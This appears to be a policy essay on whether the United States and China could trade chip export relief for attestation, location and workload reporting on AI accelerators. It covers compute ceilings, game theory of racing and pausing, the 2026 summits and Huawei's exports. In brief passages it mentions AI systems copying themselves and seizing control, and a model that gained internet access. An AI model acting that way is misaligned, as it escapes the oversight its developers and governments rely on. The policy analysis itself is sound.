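Some technology controls have proved negotiable since 2025. Washington has mainly relaxed measures that were a few weeks or months old, under pressure from Chinese restrictions that hurt American industry. The exception is the H200 chip, for which it relaxed controls in return for money. It has not traded away its limits on the best chips, high-bandwidth memory or chipmaking tools, although Beijing asked for relief on memory. Offering a memory quota in return for governance features would therefore go further than anything in the truce.

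Divisions within the administration make its promises harder to believe. Bessent called the H20 a bargaining counter in 2025, but in 2026 his Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the new chip rule, and Lutnick's Commerce Department only issued it. A promise from one department may not bind another. Congress may also take some decisions away from the administration by passing the chip measures that senators want in this year's defence bill.

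To its credit, China has kept up its suspensions despite the new rule. But it can tighten a licensing system without announcing anything by approving fewer applications, and the shortages the leaders discussed in May show how hard it is to prove bad faith. Bad faith would be similarly hard to prove in chip reporting if China answered most requests and delayed the rest.

Short suspensions have the advantage that they expire by default, which makes the benefit easy to withdraw. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), for example, wrote that its pause of the affiliates rule would end in November 2026 "absent a future extension", which the law firm Squire Patton Boggs took as a sign that the rule might remain a negotiating tool. American officials are often reluctant to accuse the other side of breaking an agreement, but here they would only have to let a date pass. This would raise p and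 give Beijing more reason to comply. But Beijing would value a two-month benefit less than a permanent one, so Washington would have to offer more.

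## Would the United States accept the same features on its own chips?

Offering China memory, tools or tariff cuts would reward it for doing something that the United States did not have to do itself. Accepting the same features on American chips would answer Beijing's complaint about American rule-making better than any of these rewards, and would not require shipping anything to Huawei. But the main American bill on governance features covers only exported chips, so American data centres could carry on as before.

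### Three forms of reciprocity

Nvidia and Huawei could build the same security circuit into their chips, running the same code and sending the same reports. Inspectors would have one design to study, and neither side could complain that the other's version was weaker. But Google, Amazon and Microsoft also design accelerators for their own data centres, so the circuit would have to fit several quite different chips. Both governments would also have to trust whoever designed the circuit.

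Alternatively, each country could design its own features to meet a common specification, such as a signed reply to a location challenge within ten milliseconds. Companies could then adapt the security circuits they already have. The Americans would have to examine Huawei's circuit, and the Chinese would have to examine those of Nvidia, Google and other American companies. The two sides could easily spend years arguing over whether one circuit was as hard to forge as another.

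Reciprocity could also mean limits on computing power itself, such as a cap on a country's total, on its largest data centre or on a single training run. The two countries' chips wouldn't then need the same features, and the governments could start with registries and inspectors.

Workload reports would be the most sensitive disclosure for an American laboratory such as OpenAI or Anthropic. If the reports gave the computation, data and model size of each large run, rather than only confirming that it had stayed under a limit, Chinese developers would learn roughly how the Americans had trained a model that China couldn't yet match. Cloud companies would worry more about business secrets, such as how many chips they had, how busy the chips were and which customers were training models.

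Location reports could expose American military sites, so the Pentagon would want an exemption like the one in Johnson's 1967 safeguards offer. The exemption would be hard to define, because the Pentagon buys computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which also serve ordinary customers. It would have to apply to particular buildings, and China would claim the same for its own. Either country could then get around a ceiling on its total computing power by putting extra chips in exempt buildings.

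### How far ahead the United States is

The China analyst Dan Wang wrote in November in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States has about seven times as much computing capacity as China and that its leading labs are six to nine months ahead. The gap in current production is larger, since Huawei's 2026 output provides less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's.

China has more computing power than Huawei's output suggests because Chinese companies also use foreign chips, many of them smuggled. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled in by the end of 2025. That is about a third of China's computing power, which implies a total of about 2 million H100 equivalents. The smuggling estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the total is also uncertain.

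A deal that covered only Huawei's Ascend chips would miss a lot of Chinese computing that runs on other chips. If Nvidia put the features in every chip, including those it sells to American companies, any later smuggled into China would have them too. So Beijing might like reciprocity less than its complaints about unequal treatment suggest.

The largest American data centre is even further ahead of its Chinese counterparts. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia was running the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s. They estimated how much power each building could use from the number and size of its cooling units in satellite images, and used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing power,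 or more than half of what all of China had at the end of 2025. Only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028.

The estimate of 81,000 has a range of 36,000 to 141,000. Signed reports from the chips could replace it with a count, which would be valuable to Washington. Beijing would gain less from a similar count of American chips, because American companies disclose much more about their data centres. Beijing would gain more than Washington from workload reports, since the Americans have more advanced training methods to protect. If both countries adopted the same features, China would therefore lose more secrecy about where its chips are, and the United States would lose more about how it uses them.

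### A common ceiling and a proportional cut

Suppose the United States has the computing power of 14 million H100s and China has that of 2 million. These round numbers are based on Wang's ratio and Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2025, and both countries have added chips since.

| Rule | United States | China | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 14 million | 2 million | 7 to 1 |
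| Common ceiling of 10 million | 10 million | 2 million, free to grow to 10 million | 5 to 1 at first |
| Common ceiling of 2 million | 2 million | 2 million | None |
| Cut of 20% each | 11.2 million | 1.6 million | 7 to 1 |

Under a common ceiling of 10 million, American companies would have to switch off more than a quarter of their computing power, while Chinese companies would not have to switch off any. China would still need about nine years to add the 8 million that would bring it to the ceiling at Huawei's 2026 rate of 880,000 a year, or less if production grew.

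A proportional cut of 20% would take 2.8 million chips from the United States, which is more than China's entire stock, and 0.4 million from China. American negotiators would point to their larger cut, and Chinese negotiators would point out that the deal formalized a seven-to-one disadvantage. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 similarly allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States and to Britain. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it was leaving the treaty.

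A ceiling on single training runs would stop American companies from training a much larger model than anyone else, but they could still run more experiments and serve more customers. If the limit were 10^26 operations and chips worked at 40% of their peak speed, Horinger would need about 36 days to reach it, and Colossus 2 could complete 14 runs of that size in the same time. Washington would probably find a ceiling on single runs easier to accept than any ceiling on its total computing power, but Beijing would get less from it.

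### What Americans have been willing to accept

#### The Chip Security Act

Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop AI chip smuggling to China (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*).

The bill had not become law by early December. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that Congress may add it and other chip measures to the defence bill. Interest in them has grown since national security concerns led Jensen Huang to resign from Nvidia in November, although the company reinstated him 11 days later. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing.

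None of this would give Beijing reciprocity. In the August 2025 text from the House Rules Committee, the location requirement also covers re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, but Nvidia could sell the same chip to a data centre in Texas without meeting that requirement. Even for chips abroad, the July 2025 draft would let American companies certify that they still had all their chips and controlled them securely, instead of using timed location checks.

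An amendment from the bill's sponsor, Huizenga (2026), goes slightly further and would have officials develop incentives for "industry-wide incorporation" of the security mechanisms. That might put them into chips for American customers too, but the purpose would still be to find diverted or misused chips.

An export rule could unintentionally make reciprocity easier. If Nvidia found it cheaper to make one version of each chip, its American customers would get the circuit too. Washington could then require them to use it without any new engineering, but they would still have to agree to report to an inspectorate that answered partly to Beijing.

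#### Nvidia's position

Nvidia has rejected any feature that would let an outsider disable its chips. In August 2025, after the Chinese regulator summoned the company, its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that such features would help hackers and hostile governments. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s American scheme that would have given the government access to encrypted phone calls. Researchers found flaws in it, and the government gave it up.

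Reber did not object to optional software that the customer controls. Nvidia now offers such software, Fleet Intelligence, which lets data centre operators monitor their own chips, including their location.

Nvidia's staff have also been more positive in private, according to Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the Chip Security Act. He told MIT Technology Review that when he raised the bill's requirements with them, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). In March, Nvidia's trade association had called the same requirements "potentially infeasible". Foster wants the bill to pass and has nothing in writing from Nvidia (Bot Mutiny, *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking*, 2026), but his account fits with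 the software Nvidia has already produced.

Control therefore looks like a bigger obstacle than engineering. Customers can decline to use Fleet Intelligence, but a deal with China would need reports that customers couldn't withhold, and it might also need usage limits. A fixed ruleset that nobody could change remotely would come closer to meeting Reber's objection than a licence that a government could refuse to renew.

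#### Limits on American laboratories

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, under the accord, each company that trains frontier models should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee that supervises the rest.

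Unlike the Chip Security Act, the accord applies within the United States, but it is voluntary and creates no new regulation. Trump called it "morally binding". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the work as finished (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

China could not check any of this, because the auditors will report to the companies' boards. But an auditor who already knew the size of a company's training runs could later confirm to an international body that the runs were within an agreed limit, and the company would not have to show its records to foreign inspectors.

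Amodei wants binding rules but opposes a general pause. In September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower progress in AI capabilities. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded favourably. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

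Axios reported that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company was trying to write rules that suited it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Karpf had made a related objection to the September essay from a different political direction. He agreed that a race driven by profit was dangerous, but he did not think the company winning it should decide how fast everyone went.

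If Congress passed something like Amodei's plan, the United States would have limits on its own AI labs that it could ask China to match. But Sacks objects to such limits even when only Americans would enforce them, so he is unlikely to accept a version that lets China check compliance.

### Making an American promise last

Congress would have to make most of an American promise on reciprocity, because the next president could drop a voluntary accord. A statute could require the features in every advanced chip that American companies installed, and no president could repeal it alone. But the members who voted 42–0 for the Chip Security Act were voting to restrict China, and many of them might oppose a bill that put checks on American data centres for China's benefit. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate.

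Presidents can also decline to enforce a law. In 2024 Congress passed a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. President Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it and extended the deadline several times. His decision helped a Chinese company, but Chinese officials will remember how little the law constrained him.

A treaty would carry more diplomatic weight and would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate. But it might not last longer than a statute. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Trump left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, each after six months' notice and without a Senate vote. A treaty on chips would probably have a similar exit clause, so Beijing could count on little more than advance notice of a withdrawal.

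Features fixed in the hardware would stay in place whoever was president, but only in chips that companies had already bought. Suppose all American chips had the features, the country's computing power doubled every year, and a new president let companies install chips without them. Chips with the features would provide half of the total after one year and a quarter after two. Nvidia would also need to design the features so that it couldn't switch them off with a software update, but then a security flaw in the silicon would remain until the owner replaced the chip.

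A statute combined with fixed hardware would probably protect Beijing best. If Congress repealed the law, the existing chips would keep reporting while China decided how to respond. China could also add the features to its own chips at the same pace as American companies, so that neither side was exposed for long.

### Why would the leader agree?

In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and that their task now is largely to avoid squandering their advantage. On this view, a common ceiling would favor China, because the United States would give up computing power it already had in exchange for a promise from a country that couldn't build as much anyway.

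Arms control supporters' usual reply, that a leader should agree to limits before its rival catches up, is weak here for at least the next two years. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, but Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should roughly triple over the same period. Washington can wait, and it may get better terms if Huawei's progress disappoints Beijing.

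A better reply is that governance features need not limit anything. Features that only count chips and confirm where they are would leave the American lead intact, so the objection to a common ceiling doesn't apply to them. Washington would learn more about China's data centres than it can from photographs of cooling towers, and it would disclose little about American ones that Beijing couldn't already find out.

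The American lead in models is also much shorter than the lead in computing power suggests. If American laboratories waited 60 to 90 days between generations, as Amodei proposes, and Chinese laboratories didn't, a single wait could use up a fifth to a half of a six-to-nine-month lead. Anyone who wants American companies to slow down therefore has a reason to want China to slow down too, and to want a way to check that it has. Anthropic's two positions are also easier to reconcile, since a bigger lead would give American companies more time to wait. But a bigger lead would not make a common ceiling attractive to them, because the ceiling would take that lead away.

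Sacks's reaction suggests that the current administration doesn't want its laboratories to slow down, in which case this argument has little appeal for it. For now, it might accept at most equivalent location and inventory features on commercial chips in both countries, with military sites exempt. It could later accept a high ceiling on single training runs if Congress had already imposed one at home. Such a deal would give Beijing equal treatment but no extra computing power, so if Beijing mainly wants to help Huawei make more chips, it would also ask for memory or tools.

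## Is the shared risk of an AI catastrophe reason enough?

China might accept governance features without getting anything else in return if both governments feared an AI catastrophe and each doubted that the other would refrain from building dangerous systems. An AI system that escaped its developers' control in one country could harm both, so each would benefit from evidence that the other wasn't building a system that could escape. This argument works only if leaders in both countries believe in the danger, and in public Xi Jinping takes it more seriously than Donald Trump does.

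### How fear changes the game

Suppose each country must choose between racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, and pausing. The payoffs below are invented, with China's first in each cell. If neither government considers the risk of catastrophe, they might look like this:

| | United States pauses | United States races |
|---|---|---|
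| China pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| China races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

China and the United States face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get a payoff of 1, although each would get 3 if both paused. Governance features could help only by exposing cheating so that the other side could punish it.

Now suppose both governments believe that any race, by one country or both, carries a 15% chance of a catastrophe that would cost each of them 20. The expected cost is 3, which comes off every payoff except those for a joint pause:

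| | United States pauses | United States races |
|---|---|---|
| China pauses | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| China races | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

This game is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. China now prefers to pause if the United States does, but it still prefers to race if the United States races. With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt once both governments put the chance of catastrophe above 10%.

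In the stag hunt, China should pause if it thinks the United States is at least 50% likely to do so. If the chance of catastrophe were 30%, a 20% chance of an American pause would be enough. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) give an example in which a joint pause is worth ten times as much as a joint race. With their payoffs, a one-in-nine chance of an American pause would be enough. They conclude that even far from perfect verification could make restraint possible.

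A state would accept verification without payment in this situation. If Beijing put the chance of an American pause at 40%, it would race, with an expected payoff of −0.4. If reports from both countries' chips raised its estimate to 70%, it would pause, with an expected payoff of 1.2. The features would therefore improve China's expected payoff by 1.6, and it should accept them if the combined harm from lost secrecy and the redesign is smaller than that. But most of the reassurance would come from the features on American chips, so shared risk is a much weaker argument for putting them on Chinese chips alone.

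China's fear of a catastrophe would also change little by itself. If Washington put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, it would prefer to race regardless of what China did, and China's best response would be to race too, however worried it was.

More detailed models give broadly similar results. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two competing companies and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. When the risk is low, only racing is stable. When it is moderate, both racing and restraint are stable, and when it is high, only restraint is. Restraint is harder to sustain if a company can hide its progress, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Workload reports could help the rival respond sooner, though they would show how much computing a model had used and not what it could do.

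In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also consider how far ahead the leader is and how much it would gain by winning. They find the temptation to race strongest when the two countries are nearly level. In some cases the leader pauses while the follower keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it, and American officials would worry about China doing that. Roussel and colleagues see limited room for a moratorium today but expect more as fear of losing control grows. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

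### What do Chinese leaders believe?

Chinese officials have talked for several years about keeping control of AI. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, calls for AI to remain under human control. The next month China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities, and asked for early-warning and emergency-response systems.

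Only one of the 13 points in the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China published in July 2025, is mainly about safety. Most of the others cover subjects such as infrastructure, data, technical standards and help for developing countries. Beijing evidently wants a large role in governing AI, but little in the plan suggests that China would accept foreign checks on its own computing.

China's national standards address both the loss of human control over AI and the content it produces. A framework from its cybersecurity standards committee in September 2024 lists the risk that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and try to seize control from people, but the framework is only guidance. The binding rules for public chatbots, in force since August 2023, require their output to uphold "core socialist values", and the standard for testing chatbots deals mostly with political content,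 discrimination and violations of people's rights. China also has a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, but it is a network of research bodies and cannot order a company to stop training a model.

Some Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, a group that included Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio agreed on "red lines" for AI. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Yao is among China's most eminent computer scientists, so senior officials have probably heard the argument, though it is unclear whether they accept it.

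Fear of losing control of AI matters much more to a chip bargain than fear of misuse or disorder. Beijing can censor chatbots, punish fraudsters and regulate Chinese companies without knowing how American chips are used. Terrorists could use a foreign model to design a weapon, but safeguards on the model would do more to stop them than a report of how much computing went into training it. Only the fear that an American laboratory might lose control of its system gives Beijing a strong reason to want checks on American training runs and to accept similar checks in return. Most of China's binding rules, however, address misuse and disorder.

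The phrase "human control" is also ambiguous, since it could mean control over a superintelligent system that resists being switched off or over a drone that fires without an order. A government that worried only about drones could address that worry by keeping a person in its chain of command, without opening its data centres to inspectors.

China's behaviour doesn't settle the question. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of such a race comes almost entirely from people associated with the United States. But Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to reach superintelligence,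 with more than $53 billion of investment.

If Rendall and colleagues are right, that is less encouraging for a bargain than it sounds. A government may decline to race because it thinks superintelligence is dangerous or because it thinks superintelligence is a long way off, and in the second case it would also see little reason to pay for protection against it. Katzke and Futerman's argument has the same limit. They show that anyone who thinks superintelligence could defeat a nuclear-armed state should also fear losing control of it, but officials who don't expect AI to become that powerful can reject both ideas.

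### What the summits of 2026 produced

When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Economic officials then met in New York before Xi's visit to Washington in September. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that they discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats. During Xi's visit, the governments established a regular AI dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

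The two governments' written accounts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. They differ on whether the next exchange will take place "in November" (the Chinese text) or "by November" (the American text). The American text also calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, throughout. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use this term, but the Chinese text still uses "AI".

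That difference could cause trouble in a chip agreement. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so an "SI incident" could mean anything from a faulty chatbot to a system its developers can't shut down. Neither published text defines an incident or obliges either country to report one.

The leaders' remarks in Washington differed more than the texts did. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi holds that it must develop under human control. In Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

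BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders also agreed in Shenzhen to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump gave no details. He said they had discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant. The Chinese account referred to keeping AI always under human control.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported the most specific result, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)). In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed on a narrower version, that humans should control any decision to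 use nuclear weapons.

None of this requires either country to build anything into a chip or admit an inspector. The incident channel could still be useful later. If an American laboratory reported that it had shut down a dangerous system, Chinese officials would want evidence. For now they would have to take the Americans' word for it, but signed reports from the laboratory's chips could provide some evidence.

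### Would Beijing believe the American warnings?

In 2026 American AI companies behaved as if they took the danger more seriously than their president did. Several of their leaders backed Amodei's September call to slow down. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks in August. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Xi was in Washington during this second pause.

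When an AI company pauses its work, it gives better evidence of fear than a speech would, because a pause delays its product and lets competitors catch up. A Chinese official who had dismissed losing control of AI as science fiction might reasonably reconsider on learning that OpenAI had stopped work over that risk. But the September pause lasted only 11 days, and Beijing had no independent way to confirm it. Attestation on American chips could have shown that the training clusters were idle or doing permitted work.

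The warnings could also look like an attempt to hold China back. Amodei, who did most to start the debate, also opposes selling China advanced chips, and Washington tightened its chip controls just before the Shenzhen meeting. Asia Times (2026) found Chinese state media and commentators arguing before the September summit that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing its lead, and would then tighten its controls further. It isn't publicly known whether China's leaders share that view, or what they made of OpenAI's pauses.

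Beijing's reaction probably depends on what Washington asks for. If American companies slow down on their own, China loses nothing and gets time to catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's version of restraint, the company that is behind keeps going at full speed while the leader waits for it or for safety research to catch up. Beijing could welcome that even if it believed none of the warnings. If the United States asked Huawei to add features to its chips because AI is dangerous, but didn't add them to American chips, the request would look much more like an attempt to hold China back.

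### Inspection under the threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that fear could lead to inspection even between governments that don't trust each other. A state that built superintelligence could dominate its rivals if it kept control of the system, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Rivals would therefore try to disable the project before it succeeded, first by spying on it and secretly corrupting its training, then by openly attacking its cooling or power supply, and as a last resort by bombing the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

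The threat of sabotage gives states a reason to be open about their AI projects. A government that can't tell a dangerous project from an ordinary cloud service may attack both, so its rival benefits from showing which projects are harmless. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, possibly by AI systems that would report only whether a site was building a dangerous model. Workload reports from chips could serve a similar purpose. China would then accept them to protect its data centres, and Washington would not have to offer tariff cuts or memory chips in return.

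Critics doubt the threat behind this argument. Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a determined project. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, but think either might risk it if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself very rapidly. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect sabotage to slow AI down but not to stop it for good. They add that if companies learned to resist cyberattacks, missile strikes would be the only threat left, which would be dangerously unstable. They still count deterrence among the promising alternatives to a race. Dung also co-wrote the Rendall and Roussel papers, so the three papers are not independent opinions.

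The argument also applies more to American chips than to Chinese ones. China's data centres are so far behind the largest American ones that Washington has little reason to attack them, so Beijing has little to gain by reassuring Washington. Beijing has more reason to fear an American project, and by this logic American companies should be the first to offer reports. China would have more incentive to offer them if its data centres caught up.

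Deterrence could even make China less willing to share locations, because a signed list of sites would help an attacker choose targets. Satellites can already find a complex as large as Huawei's at Horinger, but they may miss smaller or military sites. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control, the threat of sabotage makes monitoring more dangerous for the inspected state, which lowers H, the most monitoring it can safely allow. A map of every Ascend chip in China would make this problem worse, while an inspection that reported only whether a site had broken the rules would avoid part of it.

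### Can shared risk replace a payment?

On present evidence, the shared risk of a catastrophe is not reason enough by itself, though it can add to other inducements. Washington would have to fear a catastrophe enough to restrain its own companies, and Trump's public position is close to the opposite. Beijing says more about the danger than Washington does, but most of its AI rules concern content and social order, and it has never said that it would let foreigners check its computing.

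The format of the two governments' talks also makes a separate safety bargain less likely. The AI discussions in September took place within the trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). According to a Fudan University commentary, diplomats and science officials led the first round of the dialogue, but the restarted talks will probably concentrate on trade-related matters such as export controls. If so, Chinese negotiators will probably ask for looser controls on chips or memory in return for any concession on safety.

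Shared risk could still reduce what Washington has to offer. If Beijing saw the features as a loss of 4 units and valued the reduction in risk at 1, Washington would need to offer only 3 units of something else. Fear of a catastrophe could also make an agreement last longer, because a government that cancelled it would lose the protection as well as the trade benefits. Shared risk is a better argument for putting features on both countries' chips than for trading a memory quota for features on China's.

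The shared risk of a catastrophe may be enough on its own to motivate less demanding steps, such as agreeing on what counts as an incident or jointly testing a security circuit on a few chips. Rendall and colleagues think that joint safety research might succeed even if more ambitious agreements fail. Neither country would have to open a working data centre to inspection for any of this.

A serious accident could change both governments' beliefs in a week, but Huawei would need much longer to build secure signing into its chips. If engineers from the two countries agreed on a design and tested it beforehand, leaders who suddenly wanted verification could have it sooner.

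## Could foreign buyers push Huawei to offer attestable chips?

Huawei might build a security circuit without any agreement between governments if foreign customers refused to buy Ascend chips that lacked one. Nvidia added attestation to the H100 largely for customers who wanted to hide their data from the cloud company running the chips. But Huawei has sold few Ascends abroad, if any, and none of its prospective foreign customers is known to have asked for attestation.

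### Many offers and no confirmed sale

In 2025 Huawei approached buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia, including Thailand, with a couple of thousand chips. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company offered only its second-best model because it was making too few 910Cs. That May a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to install 3,000 Ascends, but her office withdrew the statement the next day.

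The best-documented bid came in August 2026, when Huawei offered Egypt 2,008 chips, 1,408 of them for training models. The chips would go into data centres for military, surveillance and other government work, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026). The State Department started assembling a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Two weeks later Egypt announced a $1 billion data centre using Nvidia technology, according to Nieuws.nl's *Egypte zet stap naar eerste AI-datacenter met Nvidia* (2026). It is unclear whether Huawei's bid is still under consideration.

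Malaysia may be a bigger customer. In September it was leaning towards the Ascend 910C for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) but had signed nothing, according to *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026). If half the budget went on chips at about $15,000 each, Malaysia would get roughly 16,000. Huawei was also preparing to launch its chips in South Korea in the last quarter of 2026 (Chen, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge*) and considering deploying them in Latin America (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*).

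Huawei has few chips to spare for any of these markets. DeepSeek plans to put at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a single data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). That is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year, and 80 times the Egyptian order. Huawei has also raised the chip's price by 60%. The bank UBS expects Chinese chips to take 88% of their home market by 2028, and expects manufacturing capacity and components to determine which companies do best over the next year or two (The Star's *Chinese AI chips to capture 88% of home market by 2028* (2026)).

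Huawei can therefore ignore a foreign buyer who wants the chip redesigned. Beijing may care more about what foreign buyers want, because it is backing a campaign to export Chinese AI technology. It could set some chips aside for export and tell Huawei to meet the buyers' conditions in order to show that other governments trust Chinese hardware.

### What would a customer want a chip to prove?

Suppose a hospital rents Huawei Ascend chips in a cloud that it shares with other companies. Before uploading patient records, the hospital sends the chip a random number. The chip signs that number together with a fingerprint of its firmware, the built-in software that controls it. The hospital checks the signature against Huawei's certificate and the fingerprint against a list of approved versions. If both checks pass, it sends a key that lets only that chip decrypt the records. If the chip also keeps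 its memory encrypted or closed to other software, the cloud company's staff can't read the records.

A government that owns its data centre has less to fear from other tenants and more from the supplier. Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* reports that the project is meant to keep sensitive government data inside the country and that state-linked Telekom Malaysia will run it. Huawei would presumably still supply the firmware updates. Attestation after each update would let Malaysian officials check whether a chip was running the version they had approved, but not whether that version was harmless.

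European Union law may also create some demand. From December 2027 the Cyber Resilience Act will require digital products to protect their programs against unauthorised changes and to report corruption. Attestation is one way to comply, but the Act doesn't specifically require it, and Huawei's most likely chip customers are outside Europe.

Buyers who also want American chips have a different reason to want attestable Huawei chips. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule, threatens import restrictions and new licence requirements for countries that tolerate evasion. A Malaysian company applying for Nvidia chips might therefore want to show American officials exactly which other chips were in the building.

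### From the customer to a foreign government

Customer attestation is much easier to provide than the kind an arms control inspector would need.

| | Customer | Foreign government |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to know | Whether its data is safe and its software unaltered | How many chips there are, where they are and what they compute |
| Fears cheating by | The cloud company, or an intruder | The chip's owner and Huawei, perhaps working together |
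| Needs replies from | The chips it is using | Every chip the agreement covers |
| Could accept keys made by | Huawei, in many cases | Only a process that its own experts had checked |

A chip's signed reply would prove little if a customer just forwarded it to Washington. American officials couldn't tell when the chip had signed it unless they had supplied the random number themselves. They also couldn't tell how many other chips the customer had left out. And if Huawei had kept copies of the keys, it could sign replies for chips that didn't exist.

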